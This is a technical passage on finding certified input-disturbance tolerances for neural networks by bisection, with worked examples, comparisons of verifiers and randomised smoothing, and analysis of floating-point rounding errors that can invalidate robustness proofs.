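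*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change, distinguishes verification, which decides whether a given radius is safe, from certification, which returns a safe radius. It mentions that a complete verifier could in theory provide certification through bisection. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) treats this search as a standard task. The search returns two numbers with the largest safe radius between them. A verifier has proved the lower one safe, a counterexample rules out the upper one, and they differ by no more than a precision chosen in advance. The property under test can be that a classifier's answer stays the same or, as here, that an output deviates by no more than a set amount.

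A verifier takes a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, usually both written as linear inequalities, and searches for an allowed input that produces a forbidden output. For a perception network, the allowed inputs are the perturbation ball, and the forbidden outputs are everything above s + η and everything below s − η. Checking one value of δ may take two runs of the verifier, one for each forbidden range. That δ passes only if the verifier proves that no input in the ball produces an output in either range.

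### Why one check settles many values of δ

Suppose δ₁ is smaller than δ₂. If no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than δ₁, then none differs by more than δ₂, so every image in the smaller ball is also in the larger one. E(δ₂) is the largest error in the larger ball, so it is at least as large as E(δ₁), the largest error in the smaller ball. Therefore, E never decreases as δ grows.

If some δ passes, every smaller δ passes too, and if it fails, every larger δ fails. Bisection works because checking the midpoint of an interval that contains δ*, the largest safe value, shows which half can be discarded. If E could fall as δ increased, a failure at 0.5 would not rule out a pass at 0.6, and the search might discard the half that contains δ*.

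The argument depends on checking the whole ball. For the network f(t) = |t| at t = 1, with s = 1 and η = 0.5, the safe radius is 0.5, but an engineer who tests only the disturbance −d would also find every d from 1.5 to 2.5 harmless. Bisection between 0 and 4 would then pass d = 2, fail d = 3, and converge to 2.5, which is five times the safe radius.

Bisection works for any family of disturbance sets in which each larger set contains the smaller ones. The sets can be balls in any norm, including balls cut off at the darkest and brightest values a pixel can have. Their size can also be a count. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who may change an image and also add up to a given number of tokens (words or parts of words) to a text. An attacker who may add three tokens can do everything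 that an attacker limited to two can do, so raising the limit never makes the worst case milder. Disturbances that do not form nested sets need a different method.

Unlike textbook bisection, which finds where a continuous function crosses zero, the search for a safe radius works even if E jumps, because the answers still change from yes to no only once. For digital images with 256 brightness levels, the ball gains new images only when δ reaches another multiple of 1/255, so E can change only at those values. The search can then run over whole brightness steps, and eight halvings cover the full range from 0 to 255. For the simulated car, the proof at 2/255 and the successful attacks at 5/255 already bracket the tolerance. If the camera delivers whole brightness steps, at most two more conclusive checks, at 3/255 and 4/255, would determine it.

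### The procedure

The complete search consists of six steps.

1. Fix the input x, its true value s, the bound η and the norm. The answer will hold only for this combination.
2. Test δ = 0 by running the network once on x. If the error is already greater than η, stop, because no tolerance exists. Otherwise 0 is the lower end of the bracket.
3. Test a small δ, such as 0.01. As long as the check passes, make this δ the new lower end and double it. The first δ that does not pass is the upper end. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, never go beyond δ = 1, where the ball contains every valid image. If the check passes there too, every valid image is acceptable and the search is over.
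4. Test the midpoint of the bracket. If it passes, it becomes the lower end. If it fails, or the check gives no answer, it becomes the upper end.
5. Repeat step 4 until the bracket is no wider than the chosen precision.
6. Return the lower end.

Each repetition of step 4 halves the bracket, so after k repetitions its width is the original width divided by 2ᵏ. Ten repetitions shrink it by a factor of about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. Raising δ from zero in small equal steps takes far longer. For example, locating a safe radius of 0.3 to within 1/128 takes 39 checks this way, because the first 38 pass, but only seven by bisection from a bracket of 0 to 1.

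Only the lower end of the final bracket can be reported as a tolerance, because the upper end did not pass and the midpoint is untested. If every check gives a correct and definite answer, the lower end falls short of the safe radius by at most the width of the bracket. One more check would halve that width.

Wang and colleagues, who posed the problem, describe the search in one line as "Bisect δ, until ∆x > η", where ∆x is the estimation error. Taken literally, this rule stops at the first δ whose error exceeds η, so the tolerance to report is the last δ whose error did not.

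Stopping at the first failure also ends the search too early. Suppose the safe radius is 0.3 and the engineer tests 0.25, which passes, and then 0.5, which fails. The resulting tolerance of 0.25 is valid, but further halvings between 0.25 and 0.5 would bring it closer to 0.3. The rule also doesn't cover a first guess that fails. It is only a sketch in a paper that goes on to solve a different problem, and a more sensible reading uses the condition ∆x > η to decide which half of the bracket to keep.

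### Three runs on the two-pixel network

The network from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is simple enough for a reader to follow every step by hand. At the input (1, 0), the network outputs 0, which is also the true value s. η is 0.6, and the initial bracket is [0, 1]. The same search can use any of three checks.

The exact check uses the true worst-case error, E(δ). Near (1, 0) the output is 2x₂, so the worst disturbance moves x₂ by the full δ and E(δ) = 2δ. This formula also holds for larger balls, because the point (1 + δ, δ) always lies in the right quarter and gives an error of 2δ, and no point of the ball in the other quarters gives a larger error.

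Interval arithmetic is a relaxation that tracks only the smallest and largest possible values of each neuron. With x₁ between 1 − δ and 1 + δ and x₂ between −δ and δ, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between 1 − 2δ and 1 + 2δ. For δ up to 0.5 these values are never negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The method subtracts the smallest possible value of one neuron from the largest possible value of the other and gets an error bound of 4δ, twice the true error. The bound is too large because it uses x₁ = 1 + δ in one neuron and x₁ = 1 − δ in the other, and no single image has both. For δ above 0.5 the bound is 1 + 2δ.

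The last check is an attack that varies only x₁. While x₂ stays at 0, both hidden neurons have the same value and cancel out, so the attack finds an error of 0 for any δ.

Each entry in the table gives the δ tested, the error that the check reports, and the result.

| Query | Exact check | Interval arithmetic | Attack on x₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0 → 0, pass | 0 → 0, pass | 0 → 0, pass |
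| Upper end | 1 → 2, fail | 1 → 3, fail | 1 → 0, pass |
| 1 | 0.5 → 1, fail | 0.5 → 2, fail | 2 → 0, pass |
| 2 | 0.25 → 0.5, pass | 0.25 → 1, fail | 4 → 0, pass |
| 3 | 0.375 → 0.75, fail | 0.125 → 0.5, pass | 8 → 0, pass |
| 4 | 0.3125 → 0.625, fail | 0.1875 → 0.75, fail | 16 → 0, pass |
| 5 | 0.28125 → 0.5625, pass | 0.15625 → 0.625, fail | 32 → 0, pass |
| 6 | 0.296875 → 0.59375, pass | 0.140625 → 0.5625, pass | 64 → 0, pass |
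| 7 | 0.3046875 → 0.609375, fail | 0.1484375 → 0.59375, pass | 128 → 0, pass |
| Final bracket | 0.296875 to 0.3046875 | 0.1484375 to 0.15625 | 128, no upper end |

With the exact check, the final bracket contains the safe radius of 0.3, and the reported tolerance of 0.296875 is about 1 per cent below it. With interval arithmetic, the search also converges, but to 0.15, where the bound 4δ reaches 0.6. The reported tolerance of 0.1484375 is valid but only about half the safe radius. The final bracket does not contain the safe radius in this case, because bisection finds the δ at which the check stops passing.

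The attack never finds an input that breaks the bound, so the search has no upper end and keeps doubling. With a cap on the pixel values, it would stop at the cap and report that every image is acceptable. Yet the input (1, 0.31), only 0.31 from the original, gives an output of 0.62 and breaks the bound.

### The effect of the nominal error

In these runs the network was exactly right on the undisturbed input. Suppose instead that the true value at (1, 0) is 0.2 while the network still outputs 0. The nominal error is 0.2, and the acceptable outputs run from −0.4 to 0.8. A disturbance of size δ can move the output to any value between −2δ and 2δ. The lower limit is closer to 0, so E(δ) = 0.2 + 2δ and the safe radius falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

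For this input the safe radius is (0.6 − |s|)/2 as long as |s| is at most 0.6. At s = 0.6 the radius is zero, so the undisturbed image is acceptable but some arbitrarily small disturbances are not. At s = 0.7 there is no safe radius, because the error at δ = 0 is already 0.7. Some disturbances would reduce the error. At (1, 0.3), for example, the output is 0.6 and the error is 0.1. But every ball around (1, 0) includes (1, 0), where the error is too large. A better camera would not change this, so the engineer has to improve the network or find a system that can tolerate a larger η.

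Subtracting the nominal error from η, as for the simulated car, is a shortcut that is always safe but can give a smaller tolerance than necessary when the output moves mainly towards the true value. Suppose f(t) = |t| at t = 0, with true value s = 0.2 and η = 0.6. The output is 0 and can only rise, and it stays acceptable up to 0.8, so the safe radius is 0.8. Subtraction allows the output to shift by only 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which gives a tolerance of 0.4.

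The shortcut is still useful when the exact true value is unknown but the nominal error has a known limit. Wang and colleagues say that their method would extend easily to this case, but that such a limit is generally very hard to derive. If the recorded label s may be off by some amount, the engineer can subtract that amount from η as well.

### How current procedures choose their steps

Most published searches are for classifiers and check that the predicted class stays the same. The search uses only the result of each check, so it works the same way when the network outputs a distance or an angle. The procedures differ mainly in how they find the upper end of the search interval and when they stop.

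In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) look for the largest safe disturbance of a single word in a review that a transformer classifies as positive or negative. The disturbance changes the list of numbers that represents the word. Their search starts with a bracket of 0 to 0.01 and doubles the upper end until the check fails. It then halves the bracket a fixed number of times and returns the lower end.

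Halving the bracket a fixed number of times limits the error relative to the size of the answer. The doubling phase usually ends with a bracket as wide as its lower end, such as 0.04 to 0.08. After k halvings, the reported value is therefore short by at most a fraction 1/2ᵏ of the radius at which the check stops passing. If the check fails at the very first value, 0.01, the bracket starts at zero and this relative guarantee doesn't hold. Elsaleh and colleagues instead stop at a fixed width, 0.001 in their experiment on handwritten digits, which is 1% of a radius of 0.1 but 50% of a radius of 0.002.

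The procedure of Liu and colleagues never tests δ = 0. It does not need to, because it compares each disturbed output with the network's own prediction for the undisturbed input, so δ = 0 would always pass. An engineer who uses the procedure for a perception network, where the comparison is with the true value, has to add that test. Without it, the check for the two-pixel network with s = 0.7 would fail at 0.01 and at every later midpoint, and the search would return its starting value of 0. Even the undisturbed image is unacceptable in this case, but a reader could mistake the 0 for a very small tolerance. The published procedure also has no cap, so it would keep doubling δ forever if the check never failed.

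*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) studies networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. Bisection can handle the jumps in these outputs. The procedure doubles δ until a check fails, then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the current interval, using at most six checks in total.

In most of their experiments, they measure a disturbance by adding up the changes to all pixels, and they start at a total of 1. If the check stops passing at 6.3, the six checks are at 1, 2, 4, 8, 6 and 7, and the final bracket is 6 to 7. If it stops passing only at 100, the search uses all six checks while doubling and returns a lower end of 32 and no upper end. The procedure returns both ends, so a reader can tell these situations apart. It treats a check that runs out of time as a failure, so the network may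 tolerate the disturbance at the upper end. This is acceptable for their purpose, which is to pick test cases that are hard to verify.

Both papers use the resulting radius to compare verifiers. They keep the network, input and search procedure the same, so a larger radius means a better verifier. For transformers with six layers, the better of Liu and colleagues' two methods certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method did. On the largest binarised network, Kim and Luedtke obtained an average radius of 0.64 with an older formulation and 3.88 with their best one, using the same ten images and time limit. A small derived tolerance may therefore be due more to the verifier than to the network.

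The nesting of the balls can also speed up the individual checks. As a branch-and-bound verifier works through the possible ReLU states, it often proves that some combination of them cannot occur together with a forbidden output. This also holds in every smaller ball around the same input. Elsaleh and colleagues store these combinations and reuse them in later checks with a smaller δ, which reduced the average time per input on their digit network from 316 to 234 seconds. In the exact run above, a verifier testing 0.28125 could reuse combinations found at 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, but not those found at 0.25, because the ball at 0.28125 contains images outside the smaller one.

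### Bisection with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing allows a different kind of check. It replaces the network's output with the average output over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. The average changes more slowly than the original output, and theorems limit how far it can move when the image changes by a given amount. These methods usually measure the image change by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The guarantee applies to the averaged network, so the system must use that network in operation too.

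Delattre and colleagues apply smoothing to a safety filter that judges an image and a text together, and they nest one bisection inside another. For a given image disturbance, they need the lowest share of noisy copies that an attacker could leave classified as unsafe. The formula for this share contains an auxiliary threshold that can't be computed directly. The threshold solves an equation whose left side increases with the threshold, so an inner bisection can find it. An outer bisection then searches for the largest image disturbance at which the share stays above the required minimum.

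The inner bisection ends with a small bracket, not an exact value, so its rounding could affect the final answer. Delattre and colleagues always take the bracket's lower end, which makes the computed share slightly too low. The outer search may then reject a safe disturbance, but the rounding cannot make it accept an unsafe one. Taking the upper end could make the final radius slightly too large. The outer search also returns the lower end of its own bracket, so its rounding is conservative too.

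The tolerance for one kind of disturbance also depends on what else the attacker may do. In their results, the average certified image disturbance was 3.99 when the text stayed fixed and 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token. Likewise, in a system with several sensors, the camera's tolerance is meaningful only together with the disturbance allowed in the other sensors.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) is the closest recent match to the problem of a perception network. Zhang and Frank start from a tolerated change in a continuous estimate and search for the input disturbance that it allows. In one experiment, a network's estimate of a handwritten digit's rotation may change by up to 10 degrees. In another, a network's estimate of a person's age from a photograph may change by up to 6 years.

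Their method first runs the network on several thousand noisy copies of the image. From the outputs it estimates C, the variance of the output under noise, and G, the steepness of the averaged output at the image. With noise of strength σ, the averaged output cannot move by more than

Δ(δ) = √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(δ²/σ²) − 1 − δ²/σ²) + δG

when the image changes by δ. Both terms grow with δ, so exactly one value of δ makes Δ(δ) equal to the tolerated change, and bisection finds it. The network runs only before the search, and each check afterwards merely evaluates the formula. A refined version also uses the known range of possible outputs. It has no closed formula for the largest shift and computes it numerically at each δ, but the bisection stays the same.

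For the age estimates, the refined version gave an average radius of 2.152 over 100 photographs. Each photograph had 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 values in total. If all of these change by the same amount, a Euclidean change of 2.152 is about 0.019 per value, or roughly 5 of 255 brightness steps. A permitted shift of 6 years therefore corresponds to an average input tolerance of about 5/255 in the maximum norm. The guarantee is statistical because C and G are estimated from random samples. In a test with the rotation network, an attack succeeded within 2 of the 100 certified radii.

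Zhang and Frank measure the change from the network's own estimate on the undisturbed image, because the true value is unknown when the network is in use. Their radius therefore leaves out the nominal error. In the rotation experiment, they count an estimate as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the truth. If a disturbance then shifts such an estimate by another 10 degrees, the result can be 20 degrees off. If the controller can tolerate an error of only 10 degrees, the engineer has to start the search with a smaller permitted shift. The network's average error was about 4 degrees, which would leave about 6 degrees for the disturbance on a typical image and none on an image where the network is already 10 degrees off.

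## When the answer can be trusted

Bisection is sound whenever its check is sound, meaning that the check never passes an unsafe δ. The search always reports a δ that the check has passed. If the check wrongly passes a δ, that value becomes the lower end of the bracket, all later tests use larger values, and the search reports either that δ or a larger one, which is also unsafe. Wrongly failing a safe δ only moves the search to the lower half of the bracket, where it ends with a tolerance that is safe but smaller than necessary.

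*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which uses a similar search to certify changes to a network's behaviour, makes the same distinction for inconclusive checks. Counting "unknown" as a failure keeps the lower end valid, but that end may then be further below the largest valid radius than the search's precision suggests.

### What each kind of check delivers

With a sound but incomplete verifier, the reported δ is safe but may be far below the safe radius δ*. The interval run on the two-pixel network, for example, ended at half of δ*. Liu and colleagues call it a false alarm when the relaxed outputs break the bound but the network's real outputs do not.

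With an attack, only the upper end is reliable, because the lower end is merely a size at which the attack found nothing.

Random sampling is usually a much weaker attack. Suppose a network outputs the average of 784 pixels and has no nominal error. If every pixel rises by δ, the output rises by δ, so the safe radius equals η. Independent random changes of up to δ per pixel mostly cancel out, so the largest output shift in 10,000 samples would be about 0.08δ. Bisection using random sampling would therefore report a tolerance about twelve times the safe radius.

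A complete verifier gives reliable lower and upper limits on the safe radius. When it is too slow, a sound verifier and an attack can provide them instead. The lower limit is the largest δ that the verifier proves safe, and the upper limit is the distance to the nearest counterexample that the attack finds. For the two-pixel network, whose safe radius is 0.3, interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 0.148 and the counterexample (1, 0.31) gives an upper limit of 0.31.

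A wide gap can mean that the verifier is too loose, the attack is too weak, or both. Running a stronger version of each shows which end of the gap moves. The gap matters only if the disturbance the engineer expects lies inside it, because the system already has its guarantee for smaller disturbances and the network is known to fail at larger ones.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured such a gap for a classifier of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. At one disturbance size, a verifier proved 46.1 per cent of the test images robust and attacks succeeded on at least 33.4 per cent, which left 20.5 per cent undecided. Murray takes this as a sign that the verifier's bound is loose for this network.

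### How relaxation produces the gap

The small network from the first section shows where the looseness comes from. Its hidden neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ and z₂ = −0.5x₁ + x₂ and output h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂). The network returns ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Around (0, 0) with δ = 0.1, the true maximum output is 0.125.

In interval arithmetic, h₁ and h₂ both range from 0 to 0.15, so the largest possible difference appears to be 0.15. As in the two-pixel network, no single input produces both extremes, because h₁ reaches 0.15 only at x₁ = x₂ = 0.1, where h₂ is 0.05. The method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same two pixels.

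Linear bounds keep this information by expressing each neuron's limits in terms of the pixels. A ReLU whose input keeps one sign throughout the ball is stable, and as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains, it needs no relaxation because it acts as a linear function there. An unstable ReLU, whose input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, has a bend in that range. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, give the usual pair of lines that enclose it:

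αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α may be any number from 0 to 1. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the space between these lines and the ReLU's graph the "relaxation error".

In the example, the upper line for h₁ is 0.5z₁ + 0.075. An upper limit on h₁ − h₂ also needs a lower line for h₂, because the network subtracts h₂. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is why the choice of lower slope affects the upper limit on the output. Inserting both lines gives

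h₁ − h₂ ≤ (0.5 + 0.5α)x₁ + (0.25 − α)x₂ + 0.075

With α = 0 the right-hand side can reach 0.15, which is no better than the interval result, and with α = 1 it can reach 0.25, which is worse. The best choice is α = 0.25, where x₂ drops out and the limit is 0.1375. (The figure of 0.144 in the first section comes from also relaxing the final ReLU, using the input range given by interval arithmetic.) Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound limit, so a program can search freely for one that gives a tighter limit. α-CROWN does this search by gradient steps.

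Branching once, on the sign of z₁, removes the remaining error. If z₁ is negative, h₁ is 0 and so is the output. If z₁ is zero or positive, h₁ equals z₁, and with α = 0.5 the limit on h₁ − h₂ becomes 1.25x₁, which is at most 0.125, the true maximum. In this network all the limits grow in proportion to δ, so each method gives its own tolerance.

| Method | Upper limit on the output at δ = 0.1 | Tolerance found for η = 0.15 |
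|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.15 | 0.100 |
| Linear bounds with the best slope | 0.1375 | 0.109 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0.125 | 0.120 |

The last value is the safe radius. Each split also adds a condition, such as z₁ ≥ 0. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that a simple pass through the network cannot use this condition, because it bounds each neuron separately. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) adds these conditions to the linear bounds using extra adjustable numbers. The bounds are sound for any non-negative values of these numbers, so here too the program can optimise them freely.

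Linear bounds usually get looser as δ increases, because more neurons become unstable and their ranges widen. Around (1, 0), both hidden neurons of the two-pixel network are stable up to δ = 0.5. The bounds are exact in that range, and bisection with them would converge to the safe radius of 0.3 without branching.

### When a larger ball is easier to prove

The true worst-case error E(δ) never falls as δ grows, but a verifier's upper limit on it can fall. This cannot happen with interval arithmetic. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves that it is inclusion isotonic on neural networks, meaning that a larger input range never leads to a narrower output range. Linear bounds lack this guarantee. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) notes in an appendix that CROWN, the standard method for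 computing them, is not inclusion isotonic.

One cause is the choice of the lower slope. A common rule sets it to 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below, and to 0 otherwise. The effect is visible in a network with one pixel:

f(x) = x − ReLU(x − 0.1)

The output equals the pixel value x up to 0.1 and stays at 0.1 for larger x. Suppose the pixel is black (x = 0), so its value can only rise. If the true value s is 0 and η = 0.15, the error never exceeds 0.1, which is below η, so every δ is safe.

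For δ up to 0.2, the rule sets the slope to 0, and the upper limit on the output is δ. Above 0.2, the neuron's range extends further above zero than below, so the slope switches to 1 and the limit falls to 0.1. The verifier therefore proves every δ up to 0.15, fails between 0.15 and 0.2, and succeeds again above 0.2.

A search that starts at 0.01 and doubles would pass at 0.08, fail at 0.16 and converge to 0.15. A search that starts with the largest possible disturbance, δ = 1, would pass at once. Both answers are sound, because the verifier proved each reported δ directly. The proof at δ = 1 also covers the range where the smaller checks failed, since the larger ball contains every image in the smaller ones. The first search's answer of 0.15 is therefore a valid tolerance, but not the largest provable δ.

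Bisection alone cannot detect this, because it never tests values above its upper end. Checking a few larger values as a precaution takes little compute, and any value that passes is a valid new lower end. Optimising the slope removes the problem in this example, since the limit then never exceeds 0.1. In a large network, however, the optimiser may stop early and happen to find better slopes for the larger ball than for the smaller one.

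### Proofs about real numbers and networks in floating point

The analysis so far has treated the network as a function on real numbers. The deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. Evaluated from left to right in the common 32-bit format (float32), 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A proof about the real-number function therefore does not automatically apply to the program in the car.

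Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate actual proofs. They tested a complete verifier on 32 images from each of two collections, using five standard ways of computing the same network. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then searched the supposedly safe ball around it and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. An incomplete verifier, CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the adjusted ones, so its looseness gave some protection.

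Verifiers can wrongly approve unsafe regions even when the brightness of the images has not been adjusted. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found a counterexample for each of a set of unaltered digit images, then used verifiers to check the ball around each image that just reached its counterexample. None of these balls was safe, but a verifier based on integer programming approved 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8 per cent) for an ordinarily trained network. A verifier from the CROWN family approved 53 of 2,078 (2.6 per cent) for a much smaller network.

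Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number function, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program can produce. They built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or the order of the additions. One correctly classified 98.11 per cent of test digits when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.11 per cent when it handled one at a time. All ten configurations of well-known verifiers that they tested missed the precision-sensitive network and the hardest of the three order-sensitive ones.

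These networks were sabotaged, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary networks fail. It does show that a tolerance is specific to a combination of network, software and hardware. Interval arithmetic is practically sound if the deployed program always adds in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues prove that this guarantee does not hold in general if the order can vary.

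### Certifiers that account for rounding

The verifier is also a program, with its own rounding errors and bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by δ moves the output by at most Lδ. An error in the program made it compute far too small a constant for networks with very small weights. For one network that the team had rescaled to trigger the error, the program certified 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test digits as both correctly classified and robust. The team found counterexamples for 8,682 of those images.

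They then wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code, and used exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. This rules out such errors in the certifier, but its guarantee still assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers.

Murray tested whether that assumption matters. On three normally trained float32 networks, he found false certificates only for tiny disturbances, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual disturbance sizes. He then added large constants inside the networks that cancel out in real arithmetic but cause large rounding errors in float32. For the digit network, the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, and the search refuted 24 of these approvals. For the CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 approvals, or 7.9 per cent of them. In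 every refuted pair, both images had pixel values that were whole brightness steps, so limiting the guarantee to real camera images would not have helped.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant for the real-number function and adds separate limits on rounding. He proves the result for classifiers, but the same argument works for an estimate such as a distance. If f̂(x) is the estimate that the deployed network actually computes, a disturbance δ is safe when

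|f̂(x) − s| + Lδ + R₀ + R(δ) ≤ η

Here R₀ bounds the rounding error at the undisturbed image, and R(δ) bounds it at every image in the ball. The four terms account for the measured nominal error, the effect of the disturbance in real arithmetic, and the rounding error before and after the disturbance. Bisection on δ still works because Lδ and R(δ) both grow with δ.

The trade-off is that fewer images are certified. The table gives the percentage of test images certified at a fixed disturbance size, measured in the Euclidean norm. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the rounding limits.

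| Image collection | Disturbance | Real arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the images rather than the size of the network, since the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on a collection of handwritten characters. The rounding limits grow with the Euclidean norm of the whole image, which is about 207 times the disturbance for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for the characters. The loss may therefore also be large for high-resolution camera images with small tolerances. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic removed the loss on every network tested. With 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing.

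Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program. Few alternatives exist, because most verifiers, including the competition winner α,β-CROWN, assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. One alternative is the float32 mode of GPUPoly, which verified 90.46 per cent of the MNIST digits but at most 0.02 per cent of the images in each of four other collections.

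### Why the edge of the bracket needs a margin

Extra digits in the reported tolerance δ can make it less trustworthy. Bisection moves δ towards the point where the verifier's limit on the error equals η, so with an exact check, more halvings leave less room for rounding. In the two-pixel example, seven halvings gave a δ of 0.296875, where the worst-case error is 0.00625 below η. After twenty halvings, the gap would be less than two millionths. Jia and Rinard found a counterexample in all 35 cases where the network's classification margin was below about one millionth, and in one case where it was about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

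A loose verifier is less exposed to rounding errors because the true error is usually well below η when it stops. This margin is unreliable, however, because its size is unknown and a manipulated network can have rounding errors large enough to exceed it.

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed amount from the value the search found, for example reporting 0.09999 instead of 0.1, is not a sound remedy for rounding errors in general. These errors grow with the number of inputs and operations, and Jin's team built a simple linear classifier that could still be attacked after a deduction of 0.1.

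Taking the margin from η is better, because the rounding error appears there. If ρ is a proved limit on the difference, anywhere in the ball, between the deployed estimate and the one computed in exact real arithmetic, the search can use η − ρ instead of η. The verifier must also round its own bounds outwards, moving each lower limit down and each upper limit up. When Jin and colleagues rounded bounds this way for linear classifiers, their attacks stopped succeeding. Without a proved ρ, an engineer can compare the deployed network with a 64-bit version on many images and subtract several times the largest difference from η. That covers ordinary rounding in a network that wasn't built to exploit rounding errors, but it is not a proof.

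A network can also be designed to avoid rounding error. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to fixed steps, coarse enough that the program can round every result back to its exact value. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function.

### Statistical guarantees

A statistical guarantee can differ from a proof in how much it covers and in how certain it is. It may allow exceptions, stating that at most 1 per cent of the images in the ball break the bound rather than that none do. Either statement can come with a proof or with a confidence level such as 99.9 per cent.

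*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* compares proofs with sampling for the same kind of statement, and its results show that accepting less certainty does not always save time. The networks produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, and the task is to find what share of inputs leads to forbidden advice. For one network the exact share is 1.43 per cent. Sampling took 65 seconds to establish, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the share is at most 3.61 per cent. Branch and bound proved within 10 seconds that it is at most 2.92 per cent, and within an hour that it lies between 1.12 and 1.75 per cent.

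Neither result gives an input tolerance in the sense used here, because δ must exclude every violation. For the network that averages 784 pixels, 10,000 harmless samples are good evidence that random noise rarely breaks the bound, but they provide no evidence about a uniform change in brightness, which moves every pixel in the same direction. A limit on the share of bad images is useful only if the disturbances in operation follow the same distribution as the samples.

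Randomised smoothing covers every image in the ball, but it relies on random samples and so has a small probability of being wrong. If each check in a bisection draws new samples and has a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong pass, ten checks have up to a 1 per cent chance of producing an unsafe answer. Drawing the samples once and using them for the whole search, as Zhang and Frank do, avoids this accumulation. The stated probability also leaves out rounding errors. Jin and colleagues found counterexamples inside the certified radius for up to 21 per cent of digit images, although the nominal failure rate was 0.1 per cent.

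## When the search stops and what it costs

A bisection gives no result if the halving never ends or if one of its checks takes too long. Simple guards ensure that the halving ends. A program can also abandon a slow check after an hour, but then it has no answer for that δ. The slowest checks tend to be those close to the safe radius δ*, the value the search converges on.

### The number of halvings

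Shrinking a bracket of width w to a precision p takes log₂(w/p) halvings, rounded up. For example, a bracket from 0.04 to 0.08 takes six halvings to reach a precision of 0.001.

The precision must be greater than zero, because the search generally only approaches the exact safe radius. At the input (1, 0) of the two-pixel network, the safe radius is 0.3. Starting from 0 and 1, every midpoint is a whole number divided by a power of two, and 0.3 is not, so bisection never tests it. If the safe radius were 0.25, the second check would test that value and pass, but the search would continue, with the upper end moving down from 0.5 towards 0.25 without reaching it. A program that stops only when the two ends meet can therefore run for ever. After about fifty halvings, no ordinary 64-bit number lies between the ends, and the program repeats the same check.

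The search can find an exact answer when δ can take only separate values, such as whole brightness steps. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts how many pixels can change by any amount without altering a classifier's answer. If the check passes at five pixels and fails at six, the tolerance is five. Each check must end if the solver that handles the hardest cases is complete, because the number of possible splits is finite. That number can still be huge, since a 28-by-28-pixel image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. By proving many sets at once, FocusBranch verified 87.2 per cent of the test cases with five changed pixels on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, while the best earlier tool verified 42.5 per cent.

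### Searches that lack one end of the bracket

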